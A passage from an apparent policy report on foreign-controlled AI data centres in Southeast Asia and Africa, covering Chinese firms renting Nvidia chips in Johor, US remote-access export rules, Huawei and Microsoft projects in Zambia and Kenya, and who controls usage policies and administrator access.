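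In mid-2026 Johor had 1,110 megawatts of data centre capacity in operation, 24% more than six months earlier, and another 602 megawatts under construction. Only 0.7% of the operating capacity was vacant, compared with 4.9% in Singapore. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield, which produced these figures, puts Singapore's capacity at slightly more than 1,000 megawatts. Other estimates for Singapore reach almost 2,000, so it is unclear whether Johor has overtaken it.

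Much of Malaysia's planned data centre capacity is not in use. A minister said in November that the country's 117 data centres could draw up to 23,500 megawatts, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). But only 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). TNB had connected 4,500 megawatts by mid-2026, but the data centres were drawing only 1,054 megawatts. Some residents want fewer data centres, and AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes protests over a complex in southern Johor as the first of their kind in the country.

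American technology companies often build their own data centres, while most companies in Southeast Asia rent space. Landlords own 84% of the region's running capacity, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). The operator is often a "neocloud", a young company that buys AI chips mainly to rent them out.

| Role | Who fills it in Malaysia | Examples |
|---|---|---|
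| Site owner | Malaysian conglomerates, American private equity firms, developers with Chinese roots | YTL, DayOne |
| Operator | Neoclouds and hyperscalers | Aolani, Speedmatrix, Microsoft |
| Operator's largest customers | Chinese internet companies, among others | ByteDance; Alibaba, according to press reports |

No public count exists of the capacity that serves Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero estimates, from the owners and tenants she could identify, that 32% of running capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. The share is above 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure for the four countries would be 63%. Many of Johor's "local" data centres therefore have a Chinese customer, and some of their owners began as Chinese companies.

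### Chinese models on Malaysian servers

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, which the engineers' employer had rented in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to take the results back to China. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, but it does not appear to have published a conclusion. There may have been little wrongdoing to find, since the company was renting the servers and no chips left the country.

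The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that two large Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia, so the region may supply about 15% of all the computing power Chinese companies use.

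The largest known deal involves Aolani Cloud. On 12 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Each system holds 72 chips, for a total of roughly 36,000 B200s, and the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. According to Reuters, ByteDance wanted the chips for AI research outside China and for customers around the world.

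Aolani was to own and operate the cluster, and another company, Aivres, was to supply the servers. Aolani had been renting servers with older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani's nationality is hard to determine. It says it was founded in Singapore, its parent is a Cayman Islands company, and the servers are in Malaysia.

Nvidia defended the deal as lawful, telling Tom's Hardware that American export rules allow companies "by design" to build clouds outside the restricted countries. It also said it vets every cloud partner before shipping to it. ByteDance was not on the American export blacklist. *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the Tom's Hardware article, describes BIS as "on board" but quotes no American official. The deal was lawful because BIS did not yet restrict renting, and there is no sign that BIS had examined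 and approved the cluster.

BIS has since made the position less secure. Its November rule makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies that the law firm Morrison Foerster considers contestable (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Aolani may have less power over its customer than its ownership of the servers suggests. At the time of the report, Aolani had about $100 million of hardware, so this one customer would have expanded the company roughly 25-fold, and it was unclear who was paying. In 2025, the British neocloud Nscale got 73% of its revenue from ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, which rented more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). An operator that dependent on one customer can write a strict usage policy, but it would risk its own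 survival by suspending that customer.

Nvidia also has a continuing interest in Aolani. Aolani (2026) announced in September that the two companies would share revenue and that the deal included credit support. The deal adds 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines, for a total of more than 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 other chips, fewer than the 36,000 reported for ByteDance, so Aolani may have scaled down the ByteDance cluster or left it out of the count. In October Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

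### Whose rules cover the model

If ByteDance trains a language model on Aolani's servers, the rules that apply most directly are in Aolani's contract, which is not public. Companies that train large models usually rent whole machines, so the operator can inspect little of their work. Aolani could ban military work, for example, but would struggle to detect it.

American chip rules have more force. Until November 2026, apart from the 2025 warning about military uses, they dealt only with who received the chips. They did not require ByteDance to test its model for dangerous abilities or add filters, and the new rule doesn't either.

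Chinese law places the most limits on what a model may say. If ByteDance put the model into Doubao, its chatbot in China, it would have to follow Chinese content rules and complete the official security assessment and filing. Those rules would not apply to a model that ByteDance offered only to customers in Brazil or Kenya. ByteDance might apply Chinese political limits to that model anyway, as Doubao's website did for users in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

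Malaysia could regulate the training because it happens there. Its data protection law can cover foreign companies that process personal data on equipment in the country, so it might apply if the training data included Malaysians' records. No Malaysian statute in force appears to require a developer to test the model itself.

| Source of rules | What it covers | Model safety | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
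| Aolani's contract | Payment, access to servers, probably export compliance | Not known | Not known, and hard for Aolani to check |
| American chip rules | Who may receive chips and, since November 2026, who may rent many of them | Nothing | Military intelligence and weapons; since November, an exemption for recommendation systems |
| Chinese law | Services offered to the public in China | Security assessment and content controls | Political and other banned content |
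| Malaysian law | The site, electricity, chip exports, personal data | No required tests | General criminal and data law |

For a user outside China, the model's safety controls would therefore depend mostly on ByteDance. Malaysia supplies the land and electricity, but both it and the building's owner have almost no say in how the model behaves.

### GDS becomes DayOne

Some Chinese companies responded to the tension with Washington by reorganising their ownership. GDS, one of China's biggest data-centre companies, brought outside investors into its overseas business. By early 2025 GDS held a minority stake in the business, which was now called DayOne and had its headquarters in Singapore.

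The change did shift control in the ordinary corporate sense, because GDS can no longer outvote the other shareholders and an order from Beijing to GDS would not automatically bind DayOne. Under the American headquarters rule, a subsidiary of GDS would have needed a licence to receive advanced chips. DayOne has a stronger claim to count as Singaporean, although BIS has never said how large a Chinese stake such a company may have.

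But DayOne is mainly a landlord, and the licence requirement depended on who the chips were for, not on who owned the building. So when GDS stopped controlling DayOne, it had little effect on what could run in Johor. Garcia Herrero still counts DayOne as linked to China, mainly through ByteDance, and does the same for Bridge, the overseas arm of the Chinese company Chindata. DayOne and Bridge together hold 35% of the capacity of Southeast Asia's ten largest data-centre owners.

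The new structure has probably done more for financing. In October 2026, seven banks lent DayOne another 15 billion ringgit for Johor, doubling the total to 30 billion, or about $7.3 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). The November rule reduces what the reorganisation can achieve. It exempts companies headquartered in America, but not Singaporean ones, from the licence for chips sent to Malaysia. It also requires data centres to examine customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control" from China, which a new name and address will not hide.

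### Permits, guidance and a new licence

Malaysia's own controls began on 14 July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia, needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The measure targeted smuggling, so a company could still let a Chinese customer use the chips inside Malaysia, and the customer's engineers could still take a trained model home.

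The next American step, BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries needed a licence to receive advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought such subsidiaries had already bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, "very likely at scale", according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). Asia Times named Singapore and Malaysia as the usual places for such purchases.

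The guidance did not touch rentals, so its main effect in Johor was to make renting more attractive than buying.

BIS closed most of the rental gap on 19 November. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

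"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure of speed times number length that BIS uses for sales to China. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

A B200 is about two and a half times as fast, so the limit is around 300 B200s. ByteDance's planned cluster would be about 120 times the limit. Operators cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings, because BIS counts data centres that work together as a single data centre.

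The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops and social media. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but its supplier would need a licence for ByteDance to train a large language model on them. Chip activity may look the same to the operator in both cases, and the rule gives operators no obvious way to verify the purpose, so Aolani would have to rely on ByteDance's description or inspect the work more closely than companies that rent out computing power normally do.

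The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely to pass chips on. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The limit on rentals covers data centres everywhere, so it should also apply to Chinese companies that rent chips from G42. Critics of the July rule for the Emirates had worried about such rentals.

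BIS may still change the rule after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Garcia Herrero notes that the American trade truce with China expires on 10 January, which gives Beijing a chance to bargain over the rule.

### How Malaysia responded

Malaysia has much to lose, as data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of the national total. Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) reports that even before the new rule, banking executives said about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled.

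The government chose to cooperate. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that operators should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reported that he promised the same day to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had explained the requirements. Refusing would have been risky, since BIS threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licences on countries that tolerate evasion.

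A week later Malaysia went beyond the chip rules. The United States had blacklisted the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed, which had been Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, and six related companies that it suspected of diverting chips. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) separately reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed's founder.

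Malaysia's investment agency told data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The advice is not a new law, but few landlords will ignore it when their next shipment of chips depends on an American licence. Landlords normally know little about what runs in their halls, but they have become a means of enforcing American policy. They can evict a blacklisted tenant, but would find it much harder to discover that an acceptable tenant is working for a customer such as Alibaba. This is presumably why Malaysia is considering a law that would make companies disclose operators and chip imports. *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), also on Huxiu, reports that plan.

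Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that projects relying on Chinese customers could have trouble finding money, but that investors had not pulled out. A former manager of a Malaysian project said up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built. If American cloud companies take over the empty space, Malaysia will keep its data centres, but more of the services in them will run under those companies' usage policies.

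### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Singapore has less room for servers than Johor, but more of the companies that own and rent servers operate from there. DayOne has its headquarters in Singapore, ByteDance rents through a subsidiary there, and Alibaba signs contracts with foreign customers through its own Singaporean subsidiary. This gives Singapore's courts and regulators some authority over computing that happens in Malaysia or Norway. The government said in early 2025 that it was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it would not let companies use Singapore to evade them. It is now investigating Megaspeed alongside the United States and seeking trusted access to American chips.

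Chinese companies are tenants in Indonesian and Thai data centres, as they are in Johor, but they also run clouds for local customers in both countries. Alibaba and Tencent both have cloud regions in Indonesia. In the October 2023 count of large clouds, Thailand's only zones were Chinese, though Amazon has since opened a region there. Someone in Johor may never use the model that ByteDance trains there, but a Thai hospital that uses a Chinese cloud has to accept the operator's usage policy, content filters and suspension terms.

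The headquarters rule limits which American chips these Chinese clouds can buy, and the Chinese alternatives are weaker. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips perform 55% to 75% below an H100. This limits the size of the models a Chinese cloud can offer in Bangkok, but it doesn't change the operator's rules on surveillance or political content.

Chinese clouds could get around the shortage by renting. Tencent is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. That is far above the new American limit, so the deal now needs a licence unless the chips only run recommendation systems. Indonesia has promised to enforce the rule. If Washington grants the licence and Tencent sells AI services on the chips, its Indonesian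 customers will be subject to Tencent's usage policy while using American chips that a British company operates.

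## Africa: infrastructure financed, built or run from outside

Foreign companies are usually tenants in Johor, but in Africa they are more often lenders, builders or sellers of cloud services, and their customer is often the government. Africa has only 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026), so a government that wants computing at home usually needs foreign money, equipment or staff. Once the data centre is running, how far the foreign company's rules apply depends on what it still controls.

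### Zambia's data centre on Chinese credit

In January 2015 Zambia's government signed a $65.5 million contract with Huawei without inviting other bids. Two months later the Export-Import Bank of China (Eximbank), a state bank, lent it the whole sum. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $65.4 million loan for Phase I of Smart Zambia*, an entry in an American research lab's database of Chinese lending, gives the payment schedule. Huawei was to receive 30% in advance, 50% on delivery and 20% when the government accepted the work. Zambia could hold back about $13 million if the work was poor, but once it accepted the work it had no payment left to withhold and still owed the bank.

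Huawei built three data centres in Zambia and handed them over in February 2017. The main one is in Lusaka, and the two backups are at sites of the state telecoms company. The telecoms regulator, ZICTA, manages the main centre, which has room for 72 server cabinets. Because the state bought the equipment and runs it, no cloud company's usage policy governs what ministries do there. Huawei's software licences, which do not appear to be public, may contain some conditions.

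It is less clear who has administrator access. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that Huawei employees made up about half of the 40 people working at the Lusaka centre. Staff who maintain a system usually need administrator access to at least part of it. Neither Huawei nor the government appears to have published what access those employees had, whether anyone recorded their actions, or how long they were to stay.

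The text of the loan is not public either. Gelpern, Horn and colleagues (2021) studied 100 Chinese loan contracts in *How China Lends* and note that lenders and borrowers rarely disclose such contracts. They found unusual secrecy provisions, demands for collateral and limits on renegotiating the debt, according to William & Mary's *AidData's work on Chinese lending study draws attention from governments*. The Zambian loan may not contain all of these terms, but a member of Zambia's parliament could not easily find out whether it obliges the state to keep Huawei as its maintenance company.

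Eximbank could stop a project by withholding money. In December 2017 it agreed to lend $333.2 million towards a second Huawei contract worth $392 million. By July 2022 it had paid out nothing, although Zambia had paid a fee of $1.7 million, according to AidData. But withholding a loan does not let a bank see the data in a centre it has already financed.

Senegal used a similar arrangement. Eximbank lent it 1.05 billion yuan in 2018 for a programme that included a government data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, which opened in June 2021. Huawei built the centre and a state agency supervised the work. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan* lists an interest rate of 2% and a term of 20 years, but these are assumptions based on the type of loan. The price of the data centre is also uncertain. Published figures range from $18.2 million to $150 million,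 probably because some include other parts of the programme.

Zambia's next agreement with Huawei may change who runs the systems. In 2026 the government's SMART Zambia Institute signed a memorandum with Huawei on AI services in all 25 ministries and a feasibility study for a national AI data centre, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* (2026). The ministries can set their own filters if Huawei installs models on Zambian servers. If they instead use Huawei's managed model service on its current terms, Huawei will process their requests in mainland China and they will have to follow its usage policy.

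### Microsoft's cloud regions in South Africa

Microsoft opened cloud regions in Johannesburg and Cape Town in 2019, and Amazon and Google later opened their own in South Africa. In April 2026 Microsoft announced another $329 million for the country, partly for land and more capacity in its existing regions, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

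A South African government department that uses Azure in the country takes out no loan and owns no servers. It manages its own user accounts and data, while Microsoft's staff administer and maintain the platform. Microsoft sells a feature called Customer Lockbox, which asks customers to approve an engineer's access to their data during a support case. It does not let them veto legal demands for data, such as an American warrant.

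The department must follow Microsoft's usage policy, which bans mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's standard terms are public, but the terms governments negotiate usually are not. A Zambian police unit could install face recognition in the state's own data centre without Huawei's permission, whereas a South African unit on Azure would have to stay within Microsoft's terms.

### Cassava and its American chips

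Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, owns fibre networks and data centres in several African countries. In March 2025 it announced that it would install Nvidia chips in South Africa and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It planned to start with about 3,000 chips and add 12,000 within three to four years.

Cassava can both own and operate a site, which lets it appoint the administrators, maintain the servers and write the usage policy. A government customer would not have to accept an American or Chinese cloud company's terms. But if Cassava resold access to a closed American model, the model provider's policy would also apply. Cassava's agreement with Nvidia is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it limits who may rent the chips or gives Nvidia's engineers any access.

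The US still has influence through the supply of chips. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, Cassava's supplier would need a licence if Cassava let companies with Chinese parents use more than the equivalent of 750 H100s. That would be a quarter of Cassava's first 3,000 chips if they were all H100s. Cassava also has American shareholders, since Google and the US government's development finance agency joined a $90 million investment in December 2024.

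Price may push African customers back to foreign clouds. In May 2026 renting an H100 in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour, compared with a world average of $7.32, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). For the eight chips that might run a ministry's chatbot, the monthly bills would be:

8 × 730 hours × $13.55 ≈ $79,000 in Africa

8 × 730 hours × $7.32 ≈ $43,000 at the world average

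The ministry would pay about $36,000 more a month to keep the chatbot on African chips. Some customers will reasonably decide that local control is not worth that much.

### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

In May 2024, a month after Microsoft invested in G42, the two companies announced a $1 billion package for Kenya. G42 and its partners were to build a geothermal-powered data-centre campus at Olkaria, where Azure was to run in a new East African cloud region opening within 24 months of the final agreements. The companies and Kenya's digital ministry planned to sign a letter of intent, which the American and Emirati governments had helped draft, according to G42.

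G42 was to "lead the arrangement of" the $1 billion, so other investors might have provided much of it. G42 would have owned the site and Microsoft would have provided the cloud services, but according to the announcement both companies would have designed and operated the cloud region. It is not public who would have held which administrator accounts. Microsoft's usage policy would presumably have bound the Kenyan government, as it binds other Azure customers.

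The announcement also included some legal terms:

- Kenya would create a "trusted data zone", in which the data of other countries could remain under those countries' laws while stored in Kenya.
- Kenya would adopt a "cloud-first" policy that encouraged ministries and state companies to move their data to the cloud.
- The parties would seek the assurances Kenya needed to use "sovereign" cloud services from the Emirates before the Kenyan site was ready.

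The zone might have attracted a Ugandan bank that did not want its records under Kenyan law. Kenya would also have given up some of its authority over computers on its own soil. The interim arrangement could have first put Kenyan government data in Abu Dhabi, under the UAE's territorial authority.

#### Why the plan stalled

Reports put the first phase of the project at 60 or 100 megawatts. Under a memorandum between G42 and the Kenyan company EcoCloud, the project was expected to reach one gigawatt at full size, according to the Office of the President of Kenya's *Kenya, UAE Companies Sign MoU on Mega Data Centre*. President William Ruto said in the spring of 2026 that switching on the data centre would mean cutting off power to half the country.

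Kenya's limited power supply is a good reason not to build the full 1,000-megawatt campus, but a weak reason not to start. The country can generate about 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at its peak. The remaining 600 is 400 less than the full campus would need but, at least on paper, enough for a first phase of 100 megawatts.

The disagreement over money better explains the delay. Microsoft and G42 asked Kenya's government to pay for a fixed amount of capacity each year, and the talks broke down when it would not guarantee as much as they wanted, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Microsoft also wanted Kenya to bring in neighbouring countries as customers and guarantee regional network connections. John Tanui, the ministry's top civil servant for ICT, replied that Kenya could not decide for other jurisdictions and that cloud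 customers pay for what they use (Mwanaspoti's *Kenya, Microsoft differ on Sh129bn data centre*). Sandy Okoth, an official at Kenya's investment agency, told a conference that G42 had sought state-backed guarantees for the full expansion, which in his view would have made taxpayers liable for a private investment.

Microsoft and G42 had a reason to ask Kenya for a purchase commitment. One 2025 industry estimate puts the combined load of East Africa's data centres at 30 megawatts, so even a 100-megawatt first phase would have needed far more customers than the region had. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* reports that lenders increasingly want guaranteed revenue in countries they consider risky. But a long commitment would also have made it expensive for Kenya to leave Azure if it came to dislike Microsoft's rules.

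Semafor reports that Kenya's Treasury did not approve Microsoft's data centre project, and that by August 2025 officials and Microsoft executives knew it would miss its target of May 2026. In May 2026 Kenyan officials denied that it had been cancelled. Tanui called the talks "still ongoing", and the country's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the project was on course, according to Lusige (2026), *Kenya's Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies*. In September the news site iAfrica called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project" in the headline of Whitehead (2026), *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*.

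Microsoft told staff in October that it was closing engineering operations at its Nairobi development centre, according to Whitehead's *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (2026). Under the 2024 plan, developers from the centre were to mentor start-ups. There is no public sign that the parties have signed final agreements or begun construction, though a smaller version of the plan remains possible.

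Other American companies have entered Kenya in ways that need less from the state. Tanui said that for existing projects, including Oracle's, the government had only to provide power, connectivity and security. In August 2026 the state authority that runs Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi, signed an agreement with Amazon that includes an "Outpost", a set of Amazon's own servers that sits on a customer's premises and is managed remotely by Amazon from one of its cloud regions (Whitehead, 2026, *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement*). Huawei built Konza's national data centre, so the Kenyan state's site may soon hold both American-run and Chinese-built servers.

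| Arrangement | Administrator access | Maintenance | Usage policy for a government customer | Loan or contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia's Huawei-built centre | ZICTA; Huawei's rights not public | Huawei staff on site in 2019; present terms not public | The state's own, plus any software licence terms | Amount and payment schedule known; full text not public |
| Microsoft in South Africa | Microsoft for the platform, customer for its accounts | Microsoft | Microsoft's | Standard terms public; negotiated terms usually not |
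| Cassava's AI chips | Cassava, or the customer on rented machines | Cassava; Nvidia's part not public | Cassava's, plus the model provider's | Agreement with Nvidia not public |
| Microsoft and G42 in Kenya (not built) | Division between the two not public | Division not public | Presumably Microsoft's | Main terms announced; no final agreement known |

### Who supplied the surveillance

The most detailed allegation against a Chinese supplier in Africa concerns the Lusaka data centre. In April 2019 the office of Edgar Lungu, then Zambia's president, ordered action against news sites that had criticised him. Zambian security officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei technicians helped a police cyber unit track bloggers who ran a site called Koswe, finding their phone numbers through Facebook pages and using another company's spyware to locate the phones. Police then raided the bloggers'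 premises near the mining town of Solwezi.

Huawei rejected the allegations, and the newspaper found no evidence that executives in China had known of the work or approved it. It also did not find that any special feature of Huawei's equipment had made the tracking possible. If the officials' account is right, Huawei's contribution was skilled staff. One member of the unit said the Zambians had "nowhere near the expertise" of Huawei. The maintenance contract therefore matters more than the brand of the servers, because it can put foreign engineers on site when a government wants help.

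African governments have also bought surveillance tools from countries other than China. Ethiopia used Chinese companies to build much of its telecoms network, but Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced spyware aimed at Ethiopian journalists and dissidents to suppliers in Italy, Germany and Israel. *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examined contracts in Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia, and found suppliers from the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel as well as China. Nigeria spent the most of the five countries.

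Chinese companies are more prominent in "safe city" systems, which connect cameras, police communications and a control room. They can offer equipment, construction and credit together. Senegal's Eximbank loan, for example, paid for a safe-city project alongside the data centre, a submarine cable and public Wi-Fi. Private local companies are active too. In Johannesburg, the South African company Vumacam runs thousands of street cameras and sells security firms access to them.

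### Whether Chinese norms follow Chinese equipment

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) provide some of the best evidence that Chinese exports spread Chinese practices. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy face-recognition AI from China, but found no such pattern for AI from the United States. Purchases from China rose in years of unrest, and the buyers' political institutions tended to weaken at the same time.

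The timing may also reflect governments that feared protests, sought out surveillance technology and found Chinese companies selling it. Because the governments chose to buy, the data cannot fully separate this explanation from Chinese influence.

The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* that Huawei's technology transfers were associated with more digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies, which are more likely to have privacy laws, courts that enforce them and active civil society groups. Iginio Gagliardone reached a similar view from case studies in *China, Africa, and the Future of the Internet* (2019). He found Chinese companies supporting both Ethiopia's tightly controlled internet and Kenya's much more open one.

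Senegal's wish to keep state records at home is weak evidence of Chinese influence, although Chinese credit made it easier to act on. After the Diamniadio centre opened, President Macky Sall told officials to move all state data there, including data stored abroad. Bagwandeen (2025), a political scientist at Stellenbosch University, repeats the claim that Senegal was the first African country to replicate China's model of keeping servers at home. But Nigeria told its public bodies in 2013 to keep government data in the country, and France had tried to build a sovereign cloud even earlier.

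Zambia allows a rough comparison over time. Lungu lost the 2021 election to Hakainde Hichilema, who had been jailed under him. Hichilema's government kept working with Huawei, and in April 2025 it enacted cyber laws with broad powers to intercept communications, which led the US embassy to warn American citizens. Zambia's government chose to widen these powers, but because the supplier stayed the same, the comparison does not show what would have happened without Huawei.

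Together, the studies favour the view that host governments decide whether to use surveillance and that suppliers affect how much they can do. Credit, trained staff and ready-made systems can enable a government that wants surveillance to carry it out. A state that buys equipment outright faces few continuing limits on its use, while the seller of a cloud service can still object. Chinese companies have sold African governments a good deal of equipment outright, and American companies have mostly sold them cloud services, so it is easy to mistake the effect of the contract for an effect of the supplier's nationality.

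Spying by the supplier's home state is a separate risk. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had paid for and built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied it. Bagwandeen points out that American intelligence services have also collected Africans' data. She expects concern about spying to last as long as African countries rely on foreign companies for this infrastructure.

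### What African law can make a foreign operator do

Most of the African law that reaches foreign AI operators is data protection law. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 applies to companies outside the country if they process the data of people in Kenya, and Kenya can require certain strategically important processing to use a server on its territory. South Africa's equivalent covers foreign companies that use equipment in the country, and it allows transfers abroad only to places or under contracts that provide adequate protection. These rules are the same whether the operator is American, Chinese or Emirati.

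Penalties vary widely. Kenya's data commissioner can fine a company up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, which is negligible for a company the size of Oracle. Nigeria's 2023 law allows fines of 2% of annual revenue for the largest category of data handlers, which is why its regulator could threaten Meta with a fine in the millions.

Courts can order a company to delete data as well as fine it. In 2023 Worldcoin, a project of the American company Tools for Humanity, scanned the irises of hundreds of thousands of Kenyans in return for cryptocurrency. The government suspended the project that August. In May 2025 the High Court in Nairobi held that the project had not adequately assessed the privacy risks and that people offered money had not given valid consent. It ordered the company to delete the biometric data within seven days, under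 the data commissioner's supervision.

The same remedy could apply to a cloud company that unlawfully stored Kenyans' conversations with a chatbot. But deletion is harder to enforce than a ban on scanning, because the regulator has to find every copy, including any on servers abroad.

AI-specific law is less advanced than data protection law. A Kenyan regulator can ask whether a chatbot handles personal data lawfully, but until Kenya passes its AI bill, the regulator has much less basis for demanding safety tests or limits on what the model will answer.

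Data protection law also restrains the state less than it restrains foreign companies. Kenya's Act exempts processing necessary for national security, and a police unit could rely on that exemption.

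## How host countries and customers limit the owner's control

Laws can restrain a foreign company, but a government or customer can also arrange its systems so that the company has less power over them. Companies now sell such arrangements as "AI sovereignty", and many of the sellers are the American firms whose power governments want to limit.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and a selection of smaller firms sell to governments. It finds that the products give customers real control over some things, such as where their data stay, but more often change the form of their dependence on these companies than end it. The survey relies on public announcements, so it is a better guide to what the companies promise than to who holds the administrator accounts. The researchers' institute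 at Stanford University has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, though the finding is not especially favourable to them.

The table applies the main methods to the Kenyan ministry's chatbot.

| Method | What the foreign company can no longer do | What it can still do | Checks for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage | Keep the records abroad | Read, filter, suspend | Unchanged |
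| Customer-held keys | Read or hand over encrypted records | Process live questions, suspend | Filters continue; staff review may end |
| Local company runs the foreign cloud | Log in or close accounts directly | Withhold updates and licences | Depend on the local company |
| Disconnected system | Watch or stop it remotely | Withhold updates, repairs and chips | No monitoring by the foreign company |
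| Several rival suppliers | Stop every service at once | Control its own share | Customer can move to the least strict supplier |
| Digital embassy | Nothing, because the host state gives up authority instead | Everything its contract allows | Unchanged unless the agreement adds some |
| Open-weight model on the ministry's own machines | See, filter or stop its use | Withhold new versions | Absent unless the ministry adds them |

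### Keeping the data in the country

If data must stay in Kenya, Kenyan courts and inspectors can physically reach the machines that hold it. But Oracle would still administer those machines, so it could close the ministry's account, and American authorities could order it to hand over any data it controls.

OpenAI's offers to other countries leave the company in control. Customers in Europe and Asia can store and process their data locally, and the OpenAI for Countries programme helps governments adapt the company's models to local languages and needs. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 such initiatives in June 2026, about half of them linked to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Governments cannot inspect or change the underlying models, so OpenAI's safety controls apply wherever the servers are. OpenAI can also drop a project on its own, as it did when it shelved Stargate UK.

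Nvidia sells the machines themselves. Its "AI factory" is a ready-made computing centre with chips, networking and software, and by June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported such projects in 25 countries. A national telecoms company often runs the centre. Qatar's Ooredoo, for example, is working with Nvidia on several in the region. No foreign cloud company can then read users' conversations or suspend the customer, but the telecoms company has to write its own usage policy and do its own monitoring.

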